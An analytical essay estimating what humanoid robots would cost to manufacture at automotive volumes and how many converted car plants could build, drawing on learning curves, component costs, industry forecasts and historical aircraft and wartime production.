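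Roland Berger's projection for 2035 is similar. Including the frame but not actuators, hands or miscellaneous parts, it comes to about $5,100 for an advanced humanoid and $2,050 for an entry-level one. The entry-level robot weighs about half as much, but it also does simpler work, so it can use cheaper electronics.

Adding this total to the earlier estimate would count some parts twice. The $50 to $100 per kilogram for joints already includes encoders and drives, and the car's cost per kilogram covers the battery and wiring reasonably well. The remaining parts to add are the computer, cameras, motion sensor and force sensors, which together cost $600 to $3,700 per robot.

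## Estimating a robot's cost at automotive volumes

The components of an 80 kg humanoid add up to a manufacturing cost of roughly $3,300 to $13,700 at automotive volumes. The middle estimate is about $7,400, which is six to nine times the plain car benchmark. Todd's $2,000 is below the range, and most published forecasts are above it.

### Todd's calculation

Todd starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, in an industry that makes perhaps 10,000 a year. He uses a learning rate of 20%, which matches the history of solar panels, and assumes that production rises a thousandfold, or about ten doublings:

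$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700

He rounds this to $10,000, about what he thinks a car costs to make. He then divides by ten because a robot uses less material, and doubles the result to account for the fine motor parts, which gives $2,000.

The division by ten doesn't follow from the learning curve. The $100,000 starting cost already reflects how little material the robot contains, so dividing by the mass ratio counts its small size twice. The division makes sense only as a new estimate that starts from a $10,000 car and doesn't use the learning curve. If today's robots cost $50,000, the curve would lead to about $5,000, but a tenth of a car would still cost $1,000. Todd has made two estimates that differ by a factor of ten, which is easy to miss because the first, $10,000, happens to equal the cost of his car.

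The 10% is also too high. Later in the same post, Todd uses a 1,500 kg car and an 80 kg robot, which is 5.3% of the car's mass. Scaling his $10,000 car cost by that ratio gives $530 for the robot, or about $1,070 after doubling. His $2,000 estimate works out to $25 per kilogram, nearly four times his car's cost per kilogram, because he doubled the figure deliberately and rounding the mass ratio up to 10% nearly doubled it again.

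### What the learning curve needs on its own

Without the mass ratio, the learning curve has to cover the whole fall from $100,000 to $2,000:

doublings needed = log(100,000 ÷ 2,000) ÷ −log(1 − learning rate)

The table starts from a cumulative output of 10,000 robots. The 50% rate is the ARK Invest figure that Forethought cites, and 16% is the rate for the Model T's price.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Robots built by then |
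|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 | 500,000 |
| 30% | 11 | 20 million |
| 20% | 17.5 | 1.9 billion |
| 16% | 22.4 | 57 billion |
| 10% | 37 | 1.5 quadrillion |

At Todd's learning rate of 20%, the cost of a robot falls to $2,000 only after makers have built about two billion. That would take about two years at the rate he expects from converted car plants, a billion robots a year. The last robot would cost $2,000, but the average over all two billion would be about $2,950. At a learning rate of 10%, the cost would never fall to $2,000 in practice.

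The estimate depends as much on the starting point as on the learning rate. A starting cost of $100,000 fits the Western pilot models that, according to Fortune (2026), cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to produce. Unitree had sold about 5,600 humanoids by the end of 2025 and was spending $8,900 on each, which is equivalent to $20,000 for an 80 kg robot if cost rises in proportion to mass. Starting from $20,000 and 5,600 robots, a 20% learning rate would bring the cost down to $2,000 after about seven million robots, compared with two billion when starting from $100,000.

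A single learning rate for the whole robot is probably too optimistic, because other industries already buy some of its parts in such large numbers that their cost has little room left to fall. Suppose cameras, battery cells and other such parts account for $3,000 of a $20,000 robot. If the remaining $17,000 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and the $3,000 stays the same, the robot costs $4,800 after ten doublings. Applying 20% to the whole robot gives $2,100. As the robot-specific parts get cheaper, the mass-produced parts make up more of the cost, so the total falls more slowly.

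### Adding up the components

The other approach is to estimate each part of the robot separately:

C = (m₁ × k₁ + m₂ × k₂ + …) + F + A

Each m is the mass of one group of mechanical parts, and the matching k is that group's cost per kilogram. F is the cost of parts that don't scale with the robot's mass, and A is the cost of assembly. The figures from the earlier corrections give three cases for an 80 kg robot with 40 kg of joints.

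| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints, 40 kg at $50, $75 or $100 per kg | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Everything else, 40 kg at $7, $13 or $20 per kg | $280 | $520 | $800 |
| Hands or grippers | $100 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Computer, cameras and force sensors | $600 | $1,700 | $3,700 |
| Assembly | $300 | $800 | $3,800 |
| Total | $3,280 | $7,420 | $13,700 |
| Per kilogram | $41 | $93 | $171 |
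| Multiple of the car benchmark | 5.9 | 7.1 | 8.6 |

The low case is a robot with two simple grippers, a modest computer and no force sensors. The robot in the middle case has dexterous hands at Roland Berger's price for 2035, a $1,000 computer and a force sensor in each wrist.

Assembly is the least certain cost. Labour and factory overhead made up 18% of Unitree's costs in 2025, which would be $1,600 for an average humanoid. The middle case assumes that automotive volumes halve this, and the low case assumes they cut it by 80%. The high case uses $3,800 per robot, based on Roland Berger's optimistic scenario for 2035, which forecasts $113 billion of spending on assembly, overhead, energy and labour for about 30 million robots.

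Scaling a car's assembly cost by mass would badly underestimate a robot's, because assembly cost depends on the number of parts and a robot has many parts for its size. Tesla's Optimus has 10,000 unique parts, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). A car has very roughly 30,000 parts, counting every screw, so Optimus has at least a third as many in about a twenty-fifth of the mass.

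In the middle case, the parts valued at a car's cost per kilogram make up only 7% of the total cost. Using the cautious $20 per kilogram instead of the Seagull's $7 adds just $520, so the choice of car matters little once an analyst has corrected for joints, hands and electronics.

The joints are the largest item, at 40% of the total. For the robot to cost $2,000, the joints would have to cost about $20 per kilogram, and every other item would have to stay at its low value.

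Hands are another large uncertainty, because the robot may not need very good ones. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) estimates that a hand with six independent movements can do 60% to 70% of what a human hand does. Such a hand would need far fewer motors than an Optimus hand, which has 25.

### Comparing the two methods

The learning curve gives a much wider range than the component sum. After ten million robots, a maker that started at $100,000 per robot would reach $35,000 with a 10% learning rate and $2,900 with a 30% rate. Starting from Unitree's scaled-up $20,000, the same rates give $6,400 and $430, which is barely more than the cost of the raw materials. The estimates span an eightyfold range and depend on the starting cost and the learning rate, neither of which anybody knows well. The learning curve therefore can't predict the cost well, but it can show whether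 another estimate is plausible.

By that test, the component sum looks reasonable and perhaps a little high. Going from $20,000 to the middle estimate of $7,420 by the ten-millionth robot requires a learning rate of about 9%. Reaching the low case requires about 15%, close to the Model T's rate. Both required rates are below the 20% that Todd uses.

The component sum might be too high, partly because its joint costs come from companies making hundreds of thousands of units a year. Ten million robots would need 280 million joints, and nobody has seen what reducers cost at that scale. But Unitree's robots also make the starting point look better than it is, because most of them have no working hands and few have to survive years of factory shifts. Some of the savings from volume would have to pay for hands and greater durability.

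### Published forecasts

Most forecasts for mass-produced humanoids are between $13,000 and $50,000. They come from the investment banks Bank of America and Morgan Stanley (*Humanoids*, 2025), the market-research firm IDTechEx (*Humanoid Robots Show ROI, but Success Depends on Effective Output*, 2026), and Tesla. Musk gave Tesla's forecast on an earnings call in January 2025 (transcript in Steiner, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*, 2025).

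| Forecaster | Published | Dollars per robot | What the figure measures | Robots made per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | January 2025 | Under 20,000 | Manufacturing cost | Over 1 million |
| Bank of America Institute | April 2025 | 13,000–17,000 | Parts, 2030–2035 | 1–10 million |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | 50,000, or 15,000 with Chinese suppliers | Price, 2050 | Not stated |
| IDTechEx | May 2026 | 37,000 | Average price, 2030 | Not stated |
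| Roland Berger | 2026 | 20,000–30,000 | Price of a full-size robot, 2035 | 10–30 million |
| McKinsey | 2026 | Under 20,000 | Parts, long-term target | Not stated |

All of these support the per-unit reading, that a robot will cost about as much as a whole car, rather than the per-kilogram reading, which puts an 80 kg robot at $560 to $1,600. The lowest figure in the table, $13,000 for parts alone, is about eight times the top of that range.

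Musk's reasoning about Tesla's Optimus robot is the closest to the car benchmark. He argued that Optimus is much lighter and simpler than a car, so at the Model Y's volume of over a million a year it should cost perhaps half as much. On the same call, Tesla's finance chief put the cost of a car just below $35,000, so half would be about $17,000. Scaling the car's cost by mass would give about $1,400, so Musk evidently thinks most of a robot's cost doesn't depend on its mass. He also said demand would set the price, so the $20,000 doesn't include a profit.

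The target is not very demanding. If the thousandth Optimus cost $186,000, a 20% learning rate would bring the millionth down to $20,000. Tesla could meet it even with a 10% rate if the thousandth cost $57,000.

Bank of America priced the parts for a robot with 30 actuators and simple six-movement hands, using Chinese suppliers where possible, at $35,000 for 2025. *Physical AI, part 2* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) forecasts that this will fall below $17,000 by 2030, when makers would ship 1.2 million robots a year. The bank's yearly shipment figures add up to about 23,000 robots by the end of 2025 and 2.9 million by the end of 2030. The cumulative total would double seven times over that period, so the forecast implies a learning rate of only about 10%.

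They expect actuators to make up 51% of parts costs in 2030. If the robot still has 30 of them, each would cost about $290. Joints cost about $107 each in the middle case above, and Unitree probably pays $155 to $270 for a smaller joint now. Much of the difference comes from the design. The bank assumes strain-wave reducers in every rotating joint and planetary roller screws in every linear one, although it notes that makers may switch to planetary reducers and ball screws to save money.

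Roland Berger forecasts that a full-size robot would have $11,000 of parts. With the average assembly cost of $3,800, it would cost about $15,000 to make, slightly above the high case. The price of $20,000 to $30,000 also covers AI training, sales and profit. A smaller robot of 30 to 40 kg would have $3,900 of parts and sell for $8,000 to $10,000. The forecast is based on interviews, a model of costs and demand, and comparisons with how supply chains grew in other industries.

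The average price of a humanoid robot was $114,700 in 2024. IDTechEx expects it to fall by two-thirds by 2030 and to keep falling after that. Its *Humanoid Robots 2026-2036* forecasts a market of $29.5 billion in 2036 and shipments of up to 1.8 million robots that year, or about $16,000 each.

Morgan Stanley put the cost of a humanoid in rich countries at $200,000 in 2024 and expected it to fall only to $150,000 by 2028. That decline already looks too slow. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that the bank now puts Unitree's average price at $25,000 and its gross margin at about 60%, which implies a manufacturing cost of about $10,000. Unitree's robots are mostly small, and few do the industrial and commercial work that Morgan Stanley expects of about 90% of humanoids in 2050. But they already sell for half of what the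 bank expected a humanoid to cost in rich countries by 2050.

McKinsey describes the $20,000 figure as a widely cited target, not its own forecast. It estimates that the parts for a humanoid today cost $30,000 to $150,000. The low end of that range is more than three times Unitree's full manufacturing cost, so the range seems to leave out the cheapest robots on the market.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

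Several of these figures are close to $20,000, but they may not be independent. Musk had made the number famous before most of the others appeared, and people can repeat a "widely cited" target without checking it against a list of parts.

Nearly all of the forecasters also have something to gain. Tesla's share price depends partly on Optimus, so Musk benefits from forecasting a low cost and a high volume. McKinsey and Roland Berger sell advice to the suppliers they are writing for, and IDTechEx sells the full version of its market report. All three have reason to forecast a large market, which is the number of robots multiplied by the money spent on each. Robots with $1,000 of parts each would make a much smaller market for suppliers unless they sold in far greater numbers. IDTechEx and Roland Berger also rely on interviews with people in the industry, who have their own reasons to be optimistic.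 Investment banks earn money when companies raise capital and investors trade their shares, so they gain more from exciting growth forecasts than from accurate estimates of costs in 2035.

The forecasters' interests don't all favor a high estimate, so those interests can't explain why every estimate is so far above the car's cost per kilogram. Tesla has the strongest reason to promise a cheap robot and a lot of experience making cheap cars, but it isn't promising anything near $1,600.

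### Progress towards automotive volumes

Only Tesla has said it is installing a line to build a million humanoid robots a year, and the line is well behind schedule. In January 2025, Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand robots that year. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that by the July 2026 earnings call, Tesla had not disclosed any verified robots from the new line.

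Production has since begun. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has installed most of the line in a former car plant, but Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Tesla is still changing the robot's hands, as well as custom gears that its engineers don't yet consider reliable. Musk also wants to be sure that the robot won't wear out after a month.

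These delays matter for the cost estimate because, according to Musk, Tesla could not buy the parts it needed. He said on the January 2025 call that none of the existing motors, actuators and sensors the company had tried worked for a humanoid at any price. By July 2026 he was calling Optimus the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale, with no existing supply chain. He has an interest in making his engineers' work sound difficult, and Unitree also designs its own joints on a much smaller budget. But if he is right, Tesla is near the start of the learning curve for many of the robot's parts, even though it is far along the curve for cars.

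That also means the first doublings could come quickly. Going from 1,000 robots to a million takes ten doublings, which a line running at full speed would complete in about a year. The next ten would take a thousand years at the same rate. A single factory can therefore achieve most of its savings early, if the design stays the same for long enough.

The supply of precision parts is another limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that current production of high-precision reducers is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times what the industry makes now. At that rate, it would take twenty years to build ten million. Bank of America forecasts that shipments will pass ten million in 2033, which would require reducer makers to expand production several times over within a few years. Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

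## Checking the estimate against aircraft and other machines

Basic motorcycles and washing machines cost about the same per kilogram as cars. A new light aircraft costs about forty times as much per kilogram as a basic car, although an American official predicted in 1933 that mass production would make small planes as cheap as cars. The component estimate for a humanoid, $41 to $171 per kilogram, ranges from about the price per kilogram of a cordless drill to a little below that of a cheap laptop.

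### The $700 airplane

Carmakers were the first to apply the argument to planes. In 1922 Henry Ford looked over a small biplane and estimated he could make its engine for $50 and sell the whole aircraft for the price of a Model T, according to AVweb's *Short Final*. His company showed a single-seat "flying flivver" in 1926, but a crash killed its pilot in 1928 and Ford soon left the aircraft business.

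Eugene Vidal, who ran the part of the US Commerce Department that regulated and promoted flying, made the best-known attempt to mass-produce planes. In November 1933 he proposed an all-metal plane with two or three seats that would sell for $700, or about $18,000 in 2026 dollars. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel* compares this to the price of a Pontiac. Planes were then practically handmade, and Time's *Aeronautics* reported that few cost less than $2,000. Vidal wanted a manufacturer to stamp out standard parts and bolt and weld them together, as carmakers did. He thought 10,000 planes would be "mass enough", at a time when American companies had built 549 in the previous year.

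Vidal claimed only that a plane could cost the same as a car in total, not per kilogram. A metal two-seater of the time weighed very roughly 400 kg and a Pontiac about 1,400 kg, so at the same price the plane would have cost $45 per kilogram in 2026 dollars and the car $13. Even this weaker claim was ambitious for 10,000 planes. Ford built about that many Model Ts in the car's first year and charged $57 per kilogram for them, although a car is easier to build than a plane.

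The target looks reasonable on a learning curve, though. A company that had already built 100 copies of a $2,000 plane would have to double its total output 6.6 times to reach 10,000. If each doubling cut the price by 15%, slightly less than Ford achieved with the Model T, the plane would end up costing about $700.

Aircraft makers doubted that an all-metal plane could be built for the target price, and called it "all-mental". Their doubt was reasonable, because the metal alone would have cost $360, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*. That is half the target price, while raw materials are only 7% to 22% of what a car costs to make. A company can't save much on metal by building more planes.

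The government never tested whether mass production would work. The Public Works Administration, which paid for construction during the Depression, allotted $500,000 to the plane, Time reported, but its lawyers objected that private planes were not public works. Vidal then used his own agency's budget to buy "safety planes." He had planned to order 25 from one company, but most of the bids came from small firms and backyard inventors, so he bought one prototype from each of five bidders. Cost was not a major factor in the competition. Vidal resigned in 1937.

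His agency had more success with car engines. Parks (2015), in *In search of the $700 airplane*, writes that the engine made up about 60% of the cost of a small plane, and Vidal's agency hoped to cut that share to 25% with converted Ford engines. The Arrow Sport sold for $1,500 with a Ford V-8; its makers would have had to charge $3,495 with the aircraft engine they originally planned to use. The later Funk Model B had a converted engine that cost $400, compared with $1,000 for a slightly less powerful aircraft engine. Each model sold more than 100 planes, about a hundredth of Vidal's volume.

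### The 1946 boom

Large sales came only after the Second World War. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year. Piper built several thousand Cubs that year and had by then made nearly 20,000, including military versions.

The Cub, a simple fabric-covered two-seater, sold for about $2,200. Adjusted for inflation, that was twice Vidal's target for a metal plane. It was very roughly $110 per kilogram in 2026 dollars, about eight times the price per kilogram of a basic Ford car of the same year. Total sales of personal planes halved in 1947 and again in 1948.

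The Cub is the nearest thing to a test of Vidal's prediction, and the prediction failed. It is weaker evidence of what planes would cost at automotive volumes, because nobody has ever built them in such numbers. Ten more doublings of cumulative production would have brought the total to about 20 million Cubs. If the price had fallen 10% with each doubling, it would have reached about $38 per kilogram. At the Model T's rate of 16%, it would have reached about $19.

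### Wright's learning curve

The learning curve comes from the same period. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published it in 1936. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, he was apparently inspired by the mass production of cars and the dream of family airplanes. Wright had little data. One of his production runs had fewer than 150 planes and another fewer than 40.

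*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that Wright found labour cost fell by about 20% with each doubling, while raw material cost fell by only 5%. Later writers often quote the 20% without mentioning that it applied only to labour.

The difference becomes large over many doublings. Suppose the first plane costs $100,000, half for labour and half for raw materials. After ten doublings, labour costs $5,400 and materials $29,900, so the plane costs $35,300. The total has fallen by only 10% per doubling, and materials now make up 85% of it.

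Boeing's B-17 bomber shows the same pattern. Mishina reports that the work needed to build one airframe fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid Boeing fell only 40%, from about $242,000 to about $145,000, although Boeing also improved the bomber over that time. The lower price was still at least $160 per kilogram in 2026 dollars, excluding engines and guns, even though the factory delivered 362 bombers in its best month.

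A 20% learning rate is therefore too high for a robot's metal and magnets. But the finished parts a robot maker buys contain a lot of labour, so the rate for the whole robot probably lies between Wright's two figures.

It also isn't clear how much of Wright's curve was learning. He gave three reasons why costs fell: workers became more skilled, machine setup time was spread over more planes, and better tools let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that only the first is clearly learning, and that the others could equally be savings from scale. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend over time that didn't depend on output. If the same is true of robots, a company that builds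 ten times as many will save less than the learning curve predicts, but its costs will fall somewhat even if it builds few.

### What a light aircraft costs now

Manufacturers shipped 1,782 piston-engined planes in 2025, according to GAMA, the industry's trade association. Shay (2026) puts their total value at $1.4 billion, or about $790,000 each.

The Cessna 172, a four-seat trainer, is one of the best-selling models, with 191 delivered in 2025. A new one cost $480,000 to $520,000 in early 2026, according to the aviation company BlackJet. Plane & Pilot's *Cessna Skyhawk* lists its empty weight as 754 kg, so it costs $640 to $690 per kilogram. Controller's *2026 Cessna 182T Skylane*, a sales listing from the manufacturer, prices a nearly new example of the larger Cessna 182 at $879,250, or about $970 per kilogram.

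Planes used to be much closer to cars in price per kilogram. The first Cessna 172 cost $8,995, and Cessna built more than 4,000 of that version in about five years. In 2026 dollars, that price was roughly $190 per kilogram, compared with about $16 per kilogram for a Chevrolet sedan at the time. After inflation, a 172 now costs about three and a half times as much per kilogram as it did then, while the figure for a basic car has hardly changed.

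### Why planes stayed expensive

Flying's *Ford Failed Us* attributes the high price of planes to a vicious circle. With few buyers, makers can't afford to automate, and each plane's price has to cover a large share of the cost of design and certification. The high price then keeps buyers away. For example, a $50 million certification cost would add $50 per plane if spread over a million planes, but about $26,000 per plane if spread over ten years of Cessna 172 production at the 2025 rate.

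A lower price might not have broken the circle, because flying was expensive and inconvenient in other ways. The American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a pamphlet for American soldiers, estimated that a $2,000 plane would cost about $1,000 a year to run. Owners also needed training, good weather and an airfield at each end of the trip. The comparison with robots is weak here, because a factory would buy a robot for paid work rather than weekend trips, and demand for robots depends mainly on whether they can do that work.

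Safety rules and lawsuits, which many pilots blame for the price of small planes, probably explain some of the rise since the 1950s. But they can't explain why a Cub already cost eight times as much per kilogram as a Ford in 1946, decades before lawsuits became a major expense. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna started making the 172 again, but new planes remained expensive.

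Cessna also tried a plane with much lighter certification, the two-seat Skycatcher, which was built in China. Flying reported that Cessna raised the price from $114,000 to $149,900 to reflect the cost of production, although the higher price included equipment that most buyers had already been adding. The plane weighed around 375 kg, so the higher price works out to about $400 per kilogram. Cessna made only a few hundred, and even with cheap labour and simpler rules, the plane cost far more per kilogram than a car.

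The need for lightness explains more of the early gap. Parks writes that converted car engines weighed five to six pounds per horsepower, while new aircraft engines weighed two to three. For an 80-horsepower plane, the difference is about 110 kg, more than the passenger in a two-seater weighs. Car engines were cheaper and fairly reliable, but plane makers stopped using them within a few years.

Lightness also affects how companies design and build the rest of the plane. In a 1938 lecture, Wright said that engineers from the car industry had found a "tremendous number" of car production methods that cut aircraft costs, even at tiny volumes. Aircraft Engineering's *Production and the Industry* (1938) expressed some surprise that he still told designers to put aerodynamics and a refined structure ahead of ease of manufacture. Precision was a smaller problem, since the tightest tolerances on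 a B-17 were about 130 µm, far looser than those of a robot's gears.

A lighter part is more expensive per kilogram even when it costs little more to make. Replacing a 2 kg steel bracket that costs $6 with a 1 kg aluminium one that costs $8 raises the cost by a third, but it raises the cost per kilogram from $3 to $8.

### Motorcycles, drills and laptops

The table compares the Cessna 172 with other machines. Except for the Cessna's, the masses, prices and volumes are rough figures for typical models on sale in 2025 and 2026.

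| Machine | Mass (kg) | Price | Yearly output of one design | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Indian motorcycle | 112 | $850 | Millions | 8 |
| Washing machine | 70 | $600 | Hundreds of thousands | 9 |
| Computer-controlled milling machine | 3,500 | $60,000 | About a thousand | 17 |
| Desktop laser printer | 7.5 | $200 | Hundreds of thousands | 27 |
| Cordless drill, two batteries and charger | 3 | $130 | Over a million | 43 |
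| High-performance sports motorcycle | 200 | $19,000 | Thousands | 95 |
| Laptop | 1.2–1.7 | $400–1,000 | Millions | 240–830 |
| Small camera drone and controller | 0.6 | $300 | Hundreds of thousands | 500 |
| Cessna 172 | 754 | $480,000–520,000 | 191 | 640–690 |

The Indian motorcycle is good evidence for the car benchmark. It has a thirteenth of a typical car's mass and costs about the same per kilogram as a cheap Chinese car, so a small machine can match a car's cost per kilogram. The sports motorcycle has the same basic parts but costs twelve times as much per kilogram. Its maker sells far fewer units, and its buyers pay for a powerful engine, better electronics and a light frame.

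High volume alone, however, doesn't guarantee a low cost per kilogram. Mass-produced laptops and drones still cost hundreds of dollars per kilogram because most of their value is in chips, screens and cameras. Drone makers also keep many small models to 249 grams because the United States and several other countries have looser rules for drones under 250 grams.

The milling machine is the most surprising entry because it costs about as much per kilogram as a car, even though it cuts metal to within about 10 µm and sells in small numbers. As with an industrial arm, most of its mass is cheap cast metal that keeps it stiff. Its precise screws and bearings are expensive, but they make up only a small part of its 3.5-tonne mass.

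The printer's price may be misleading because manufacturers often sell printers for little or no profit and make their money on toner. A printer could therefore cost as much to make as it sells for, whereas shops, shipping and the maker's profit often account for about half the price of other small consumer goods.

### Where a humanoid fits

A humanoid can't use cheap mass as a milling machine does, because its legs have to carry every kilogram and its arms have to move quickly, but it has much less electronics per kilogram than a laptop. The middle estimate of $93 per kilogram is close to the sports motorcycle's price per kilogram, although the estimate is a manufacturing cost and the motorcycle's price includes profit.

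*Cost Planning the Post-War Small Airplane* (1945) proposed comparing each part's cost per pound with that of similar parts made in the past, which is more careful than comparing whole machines. For a robot's joints, the cordless drill is an obvious first comparison, since it contains a small motor, a planetary reducer, a battery and some electronics.

Suppose an 80 kg robot has 40 kg of joints at the drill's price of $43 per kilogram, 40 kg of other parts at the basic motorcycle's $8 per kilogram, and a $1,000 laptop as its computer. The total is about $3,000 at retail prices. If half of that is profit and selling costs, the parts cost about $1,500 to make, which is within the car benchmark's range of $560 to $1,600 before assembly. Of the comparisons with other machines, this one supports the benchmark most strongly.

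But a drill would make a poor robot joint. Its gears have a lot of play, and a cheap drill might last a few hundred hours of continuous running. A robot working two eight-hour shifts a day would reach 300 hours in 19 days. Not every joint would move all the time, but the owner would still have to replace them several times a year.

The motor unit of an electric bicycle is a closer match to a robot joint. It combines a motor, a reducer and usually a sensor that measures how hard the rider is pedalling, and it has to last perhaps 1,000 hours. Chinese makers produce these units in large numbers and charge bicycle companies very roughly $150 to $250 for one that weighs 3 to 4 kg, or about $40 to $80 per kilogram. This overlaps with the $50 to $100 per kilogram estimated for robot joints at automotive volumes, although a robot joint would have to last several times as long.

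## Estimating how many robots converted car plants could make

If the world's car industry converted all its plants, it could build between 80 million and 850 million humanoids a year, depending on whether the estimate is based on floor space or kilograms. Today's supply of precision gears is enough for only about 500,000. In the Second World War, the best-known carmakers that switched to aircraft and tanks took two to three years to reach peak output, and they did it in new buildings.

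### Kilograms, floor space and parts

The tonnage conversion starts from the mass of the cars that factories make each year. Todd multiplies 90 million cars by 1,500 kg, assumes that half of the industry's capacity survives the change of product, and divides by the mass of a robot:

(90 million × 1,500 kg × 50%) ÷ 80 kg ≈ 844 million robots a year

Todd rounds this up to a billion and thinks carmakers might reach that number in under five years. He gives no evidence for the 50%, and the result is proportional to it. Shulman's similar calculation, which uses 60 million cars and assumes no loss of capacity, gives 1.1 billion.

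An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, so making 90 million vehicles a year takes about 900 million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot per year, the same space would produce about 81 million robots a year.

The 0.09 figure is based on a target for a plant that belongs to the American company Agility Robotics. The plant now makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. At that output per square foot, all the world's car plants would make 2 to 6 million robots a year.

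The third method counts parts, of which precision reducers are the scarcest. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain-wave reducers a year. If each humanoid uses 6 planetary, 4 cycloidal and 12 strain-wave reducers, there are enough of the first two types for about 500,000 robots a year, and enough strain-wave reducers for about a million.

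### Why the estimates differ

Apart from the 50% loss, the mass estimate assumes that a kilogram of robot takes as much work as a kilogram of car. But in the middle estimate, a robot costs about seven times as much per kilogram to manufacture as a car. An industry that did the same dollar value of work on robots as it now does on cars would make about a seventh of the tonnage, or 240 million robots a year. The low and high cost estimates give 530 million and 130 million. An analyst who corrects a robot's cost for precision parts should make the same correction to the number of robots, since both depend on how much work each kilogram takes.

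| Method | Robots per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 844 million | Half of the car industry's tonnage survives conversion |
| Manufacturing cost | 130–530 million | The industry does as many dollars' worth of work as now |
| Floor space | 81 million | A robot needs about as much factory space as a car |
| Reducers | 500,000 | Gear makers produce no more than they do now |

The floor-space estimate would be about the same for a 30 kg robot as for an 80 kg one, so it is probably too low. A car plant needs room for stamping, welding and painting large bodies, and a robot takes up much less of an assembly line than a car does.

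The reducer figure is so much smaller because it is based on what suppliers make today. Building 844 million robots a year with 22 reducers each would take 18.6 billion reducers, about 1,100 times current production. Even 81 million robots a year would require more than 100 times current production.

Some of the missing gears could come from the car industry. A conventional automatic transmission contains three or four planetary gear sets, so the industry makes very roughly 100 million sets a year, over thirty times the number of precision planetary reducers. Car gears are larger and have more play than a robot's, so the plants would need new grinders and inspection equipment. But their staff already know how to cut and harden gear teeth by the million, and many of these plants will lose work as electric cars spread, because most electric cars have only a one-speed gearbox. Gear plants may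 therefore be more useful to robot makers than assembly plants.

More reducers alone would not raise the limit much, because torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run out soon afterwards. Planetary roller screws would run out next, at 1.5 million humanoids a year, followed by ball screws at 2.5 million and servo motors at about 4.5 million. These limits assume that robot makers get the whole world supply. However, Denain and Rivière think they have probably undercounted production, because manufacturers publish little about it.

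Magnets would become a problem later. The world makes very roughly 250,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year, enough for about 125 million humanoids if each contains 2 kg. That is more robots than the floor-space estimate gives, but far fewer than the mass estimate gives.

### Car plants in the Second World War

Todd's main precedent is the Second World War, when American carmakers switched to military production within a few years. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, had already proposed using car plants to build 500 fighter planes a day. He argued that carmakers used only about half their capacity, and that they could start building planes within six months if they postponed their next models and had their toolmakers work on aircraft.

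Carmakers replied that only 10% to 15% of their machine tools would be of any use. Later estimates of the share they reused were well over half, but those cover all military work, including trucks and engines similar to what the tools had made before. The share that could make aircraft parts must have been lower.

The United States came close to Reuther's volume, but it took four years rather than six months. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, American industry built more than 96,000 military planes in 1944, or about 260 a day. Many were large bombers, so their total weight was probably similar to that of 500 small fighters a day. Reaching this level also took perhaps twelve times as much floor space and perhaps sixteen times as many workers.

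**Ford's Willow Run plant** near Detroit, which made the four-engined B-24 bomber, became the most famous example of car methods in aircraft production, but Ford built it from scratch in 1941. Ford started production later than most other aircraft makers, had many difficulties adapting its methods, and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. For example, it made hard steel dies like those that stamp car bodies, and a change in the bomber's design could make them useless. The plant completed only 56 bombers in 1942. At its peak in 1944, it made 428 in a month, about one for every hour the line ran.

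Ford's methods don't seem to have saved much labour compared with those of an experienced aircraft maker. Consolidated, which designed the B-24, cut the labour per plane at its San Diego plant from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. If Ford's Willow Run plant had about 30,000 workers in its best month and each worked 200 hours, they spent about 14,000 hours per bomber, not counting the labour in parts from outside suppliers.

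**Chrysler's tank plant** was also new. The army ordered it in August 1940, and Chrysler finished its first tank the following April. In December 1942 the plant delivered about 900 tanks. But Chrysler reused some of its car tooling. For one version of the Sherman tank, it built a 30-cylinder engine from five six-cylinder car engines, which it could make quickly because it already produced the main parts.

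General Motors is a better precedent because it converted ordinary car plants. In early 1942 it switched five idle east coast factories to building Navy aircraft designed by Grumman. Its first fighter flew within about eight months, and the factories built roughly 13,000 planes by the end of the war. Grumman supplied sample planes held together with removable screws so that General Motors' engineers could take them apart and study them.

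### What carried over from cars to aircraft

Carmakers' most useful contributions were their people and suppliers. *The Production Record* credits precision tools from the car industry with a large rise in output per worker, because the tools let unskilled people do work that had needed trained mechanics. The average worker produced 1.05 pounds of airframe a day in July 1941 and 2.70 pounds three years later.

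Experienced managers were especially scarce. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. The time they needed to build up their management was one of the main limits on how fast they could grow. Carmakers already had people who could run a plant of that size, though few of them knew anything about aircraft.

Many of the small companies that could most easily switch to making aircraft parts were suppliers to carmakers. Aircraft makers struggled to hire them until the government cut back car production. Robot makers could face the same problem if they need a supplier's best machines while carmakers are still placing large orders.

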